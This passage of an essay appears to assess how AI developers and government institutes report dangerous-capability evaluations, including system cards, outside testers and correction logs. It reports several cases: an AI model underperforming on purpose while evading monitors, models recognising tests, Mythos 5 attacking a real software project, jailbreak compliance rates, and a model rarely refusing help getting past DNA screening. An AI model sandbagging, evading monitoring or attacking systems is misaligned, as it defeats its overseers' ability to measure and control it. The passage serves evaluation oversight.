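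Some of the omissions could have misled a careful reader. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which looks like no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio tested both models in a harder format, where the model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer format may have been too easy to show the difference. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored that advice. OpenAI had also clearly explained a similar change to the laboratory protocol test.

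Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. An official would draw a very different conclusion from those results than from learning that the model was somewhat better than the last version. The virology comparison favors Gemini, though, because the experts had taken a harder format of the test than Gemini did.

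Anthropic's report covered 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. One example with the pathogen's name removed would have helped a lot and given away very little of the test.

The grades also involve judgement. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, then all three authors settled their differences in meetings, occasionally by majority vote. The companies could object before the grades became final. Only one analyst made the first assessment of Google's report, for lack of time. Reed and colleagues write that persistent disagreements were few but give no figure for agreement, which STREAM requires when people mark a benchmark. OpenAI's 11 of 20 and Anthropic's 11 of 23 are too close to rank OpenAI higher, but Google's 5 of 19 is harder to attribute to the graders'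 judgement.

These grades describe reporting in the spring of 2025, and Reed and colleagues wanted others to repeat the exercise on newer reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compares what developers disclose, but it uses the institute's own headings, so its entries can't be converted into STREAM grades. It does record some useful disclosures. In one entry, the AI model had reached neither of two of Google's cyber thresholds but had crossed an early-warning line for one, so readers could see that it was getting close to that threshold.

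### The newest reports, step by step

Three companies published reports on new AI models in autumn 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

The table compares these reports with the steps of the hospital example. It also uses the cards for Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September, and names the version wherever it matters. The last column covers AISI's October study of why Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. "Not confirmed" means the information may or may not be public. Most entries for Google record only that a section on the subject exists and don't assess its quality.

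| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated question and threshold | Named thresholds, such as CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons | Tests grouped by the threshold they inform | Sections on threat models and capability levels | Whether Mythos 5 would still attack if it had evidence that the target was real; no capability threshold |
| Run record | 300 turns per attempt and two set-ups on ExploitBench (5.1) | Up to 64 helper agents and the hours taken in the browser attack (6) | A section on elicitation | The evidence added to each replay of the attack |
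| Tasks and attempts | 41 flaws, five attempts in each set-up (5.1) | 41 flaws, five attempts each (6) | Not confirmed | 100 new scenarios and eight AI models |
| Interval and what it covers | Not confirmed | 95% intervals on fixed jailbreak tests (6); not confirmed for capability tests | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Unmeasured errors | Doubts about what its DNA-screening scores mean (5.1) | Signs that the AI model recognises tests (6.2) | A section on recognising tests and underperforming on purpose | Newer AI models may behave better because they suspect a test |
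| Independent check | METR (5.1 and 5.2) | SecureBio (6 and 6.2) | Sections on external testing | METR is reviewing the transcripts of the incident |
| Named approver | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Limits on use | METR's footnote that it did not check compliance with any threshold (5.1) | "Exploratory" labels on some biology tests (6.2) | Not confirmed | No firm credit to better training for the newer models' conduct |
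| Corrections | Dated logs on earlier cards | Dated log (6), and a section for one (6.2) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The clearest improvement on 2025 is in the first row. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI has separate sections for the tests it used to assess High biological capability, the tests for the Critical level, and "additional informational assessments", so an official can tell which scores OpenAI used to decide the model's level. OpenAI is more cautious about cyber, saying only that the tests "inform" its assessment of the Critical level.

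OpenAI also states the levels plainly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that both new AI models reach Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry. Only GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often harsh about OpenAI, credits it with admitting this rather than avoiding the question.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a test in which the AI model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. This is a strong defence against contamination, because the answers were not on the internet when OpenAI trained the model. However, the sample is very small. If OpenAI marked each estimate as right or wrong, a score near 50% on 21 independent results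 would have a 95% range of about 21 percentage points either side. Results from the same academic may also resemble each other, which would widen that range. OpenAI helpfully labels the test exploratory, which seems the right status for it.

Sequitur Research, an outside group, used a simulation and three harmless organisms to test how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. OpenAI calls this test exploratory too. An official who quoted either result as evidence of a dangerous capability would be claiming more than OpenAI did.

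### Intervals, attempts and hidden ability

The GPT-6 Astra card shows that developers can report confidence intervals when they choose to. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past an AI model's refusals. Half the prompts in each of these tests came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so the scores also measure how well Astra refuses unfamiliar attacks.

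In a second test, the attacker can adapt over a whole conversation. OpenAI reports how often Astra withstands a given number of attacks, counting a single unsafe answer as a failure for the whole series. These results show how the risk grows when an attacker keeps trying, which the hospital test's single-attempt rate does not show. Both tests measure safeguards, but a government deciding on a restriction would want the capability scores reported the same way.

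OpenAI also warns that readers should not generally compare a score in one card with a score in an older one, because it changes its tests, graders and data over time. Even the figures for older AI models in the new card may describe later versions of those models. Officials could easily make the mistake of copying one number from each card into a chart, which would partly show changes in the tests.

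OpenAI discloses that Astra, when told to do badly on purpose and avoid detection, managed to do so without alerting its monitors. OpenAI has seen this only when Astra was instructed to do it, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring even better in some tests and shows more signs of recognising when it is being evaluated.

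This makes the newest biology scores harder to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, results fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level tests. The fall could reflect noise, a real loss of skill, or the AI model holding back. SecureBio's separate tests also found mixed changes and no distinct jump in ability. This only weakly supports the first two explanations, because a model that held back in OpenAI's tests might do the same in SecureBio's. The fall did not change OpenAI's decision, because the model stayed at High, but it would matter a great deal for a model just below a threshold.

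### A reviewer who changed the product

Of these reports, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is the best example of an independent check that had consequences. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

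SecureBio tested the same model with different sets of safeguards. One version had no biological safeguards, so refusals could not hide its ability. In another, OpenAI had switched off the separate programs that scan for dangerous biology, leaving only the model's own training to make it refuse. This version rarely refused requests for help getting past DNA order screening, whereas earlier models had refused more often in the same condition. SecureBio told OpenAI, which produced a new version that refused every such request.

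The finding showed that one of two layers of protection was weak. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so it is not evidence that customers were about to get this help. Bank regulators would recognise the review as effective challenge, because OpenAI strengthened the weak layer before launch in response to the reviewer's objection.

The timetable was still tight. SecureBio had three working weeks, more than some outside testers got in 2025 but less than the 20 or more working days that Charnock and colleagues considered. OpenAI then had four days to consider the final report before launch. STREAM has a criterion for this interval, which readers can calculate because SecureBio published the dates. SecureBio released its public summary on 2 December, 15 days after customers got the AI model.

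METR is Anthropic's regular outside evaluator. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities in its contents, and the card for 5.1 also included one. Readers have to note which product such a report describes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards. Fable is available to all users, whereas organisations must apply for Mythos. A cyber score for Mythos may therefore measure the model's underlying ability fairly but be a poor guide to what an ordinary Fable customer can get.

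"External testing" can also mean testing for something other than dangerous capabilities. The GPT-6 Astra card describes work by AISI and Apollo Research, but OpenAI lists it under alignment and under how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. This work does not confirm the model's cyber or biology scores. A commissioner who reads that AISI tested Astra should ask what the tests covered.

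### Mistakes that developers admit

Logging corrections is one of the better practices in these cards. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. It removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. The second mistake is a good reason for outside testers to publish under their own names, as SecureBio does, so that readers can compare the testers' account with the developer's.

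Two days after the Fable 5 card came out in June, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that were labelled with the wrong AI model's name. It also corrected the reported setting at which Fable 5 had performed best on one benchmark, from "max effort" to "high effort". OpenAI corrected a more substantial error in the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September, 19 days after publishing it. It revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

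British statisticians are expected to explain the nature and scale of a change. Anthropic's entry on the effort level does this by giving the old and new values. Its note of "a minor error" in a chart description explains neither. OpenAI's HealthBench entry gives the cause but not the size, so a reader without the old card cannot tell whether the correction was trivial. In another entry, OpenAI says it removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion. That may well have been sensible, but a statistics office would normally keep the old version where people could find it.

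None of these entries changes a dangerous-capability score. The scores may have been right, or fewer people may be able to check them. Anyone who reads the card can spot a misplaced quotation or a wrong label, but finding a fault in private grading code requires access to the code. A long log could come from a careless first draft, or from a company that corrects small errors other companies leave alone.

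### Whether government institutes meet their own rules

AISI's study of Mythos 5 does well on two requirements of the AQuA Book. Its researchers documented what they did, including how they edited the summaries that Mythos 5 worked from, and they described an important limitation, which is that they were uncertain why the newer AI models behaved better.

The other two requirements are an independent check and an approver who reviews the evidence of that check. AISI approves its reports internally but does not name the approver in its general account of its methods. METR's review of the incident transcripts is independent, but it started after publication, whereas an assurer normally finishes before anyone uses the result.

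There is no confirmed example of AISI publishing an assurance statement with an evaluation, or of its parent department, DSIT, including an AISI evaluation in a list of business-critical models. Neither gap would prove a breach. AISI can meet all four requirements with internal records. DSIT may have used an exemption from the list, or it may think that no AISI result yet carries enough weight to be business-critical. That view would be hard to defend if ministers were using an AISI result to decide on a restriction.

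DSIT could remove most of the doubt with little effort. It could publish how many AI evaluations it has left off the list, without naming them, and AISI could state in each report who checked it, who approved it, what it is for and when it expires. Neither change would help a developer game the test.

In September 2025, America's CAISI evaluated three AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the evaluation as a reason not to rely on foreign AI.

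CAISI deserves credit for naming the models and releasing a technical report with its announcement. Anybody can download the DeepSeek models, so outsiders can repeat much of the work in a way that they cannot for a model on a company's servers. The gap of 86 points is also far too large to be due to chance. The choice of jailbreak and of American models is more open to question, since a developer may have trained its models to resist one well-known technique and left them open to others.

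Lutnick's comments appeared in the same announcement as the findings. This would have broken a British rule that keeps ministers' remarks out of statistical releases so that readers can tell the figures from the politics. America has no such rule for evaluations of this kind, and the comments do not make the figures wrong. But they make it harder for a sceptical reader, particularly a foreign one, to believe that CAISI would have published the opposite result as promptly.

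American rules apply to the evaluation itself because a federal agency published it. If NIST classed it as "influential", stricter rules on reproducibility and peer review applied too. It seems a strong candidate for that label, since a cabinet secretary used it to warn the public away from a product. It is not confirmed whether NIST classed it that way or had it peer reviewed. This should be easier to establish than in Britain, because US agencies must post online their peer review plans for influential scientific information.

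### What a missing entry can show

If a public report doesn't mention a check, that is evidence that the developer didn't do it. The evidence is stronger when developers who do the check usually report it. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer had a second person check its grading code. If developers who do this mention it half the time, and the others never claim to have done it, the omission lowers the chance to 67% (0.40 ÷ 0.60). If developers who do it mention it 95% of the time, the omission lowers the chance to 17% (0.04 ÷ 0.24).

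A company that has the number of attempts and the interval has little reason to leave them out, since they take up half a line and don't help an attacker. Developers have more reason to keep details of elicitation secret, for the reasons Reed and colleagues acknowledge. The case for withholding an approver's name is probably somewhere in between, because a company might reasonably want to protect its staff from harassment.

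Companies do some checking that is not in their system cards. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, for example, has sections on what the company redacted, changes to how it reviews such reports, and a review that takes place before staff use a new AI model internally. Many of the table's "not confirmed" entries may therefore have an answer in a company's files.

Unpublished checks are not necessarily good, though. Anthropic's first search for cyber incidents, an internal check, missed a set of transcripts. Nobody outside the company could have noticed, because outsiders could not see what the search had covered.

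A department could turn the table's nine rows into a one-page questionnaire, which the assurer would send to the developer before a minister uses a score. For each row, the assurer would record whether the department has seen the evidence, has only the company's word, or was refused an answer. The developer could answer in confidence, and the minister would learn more from a refusal to say how many attempts produced a score than from a blank in a system card.
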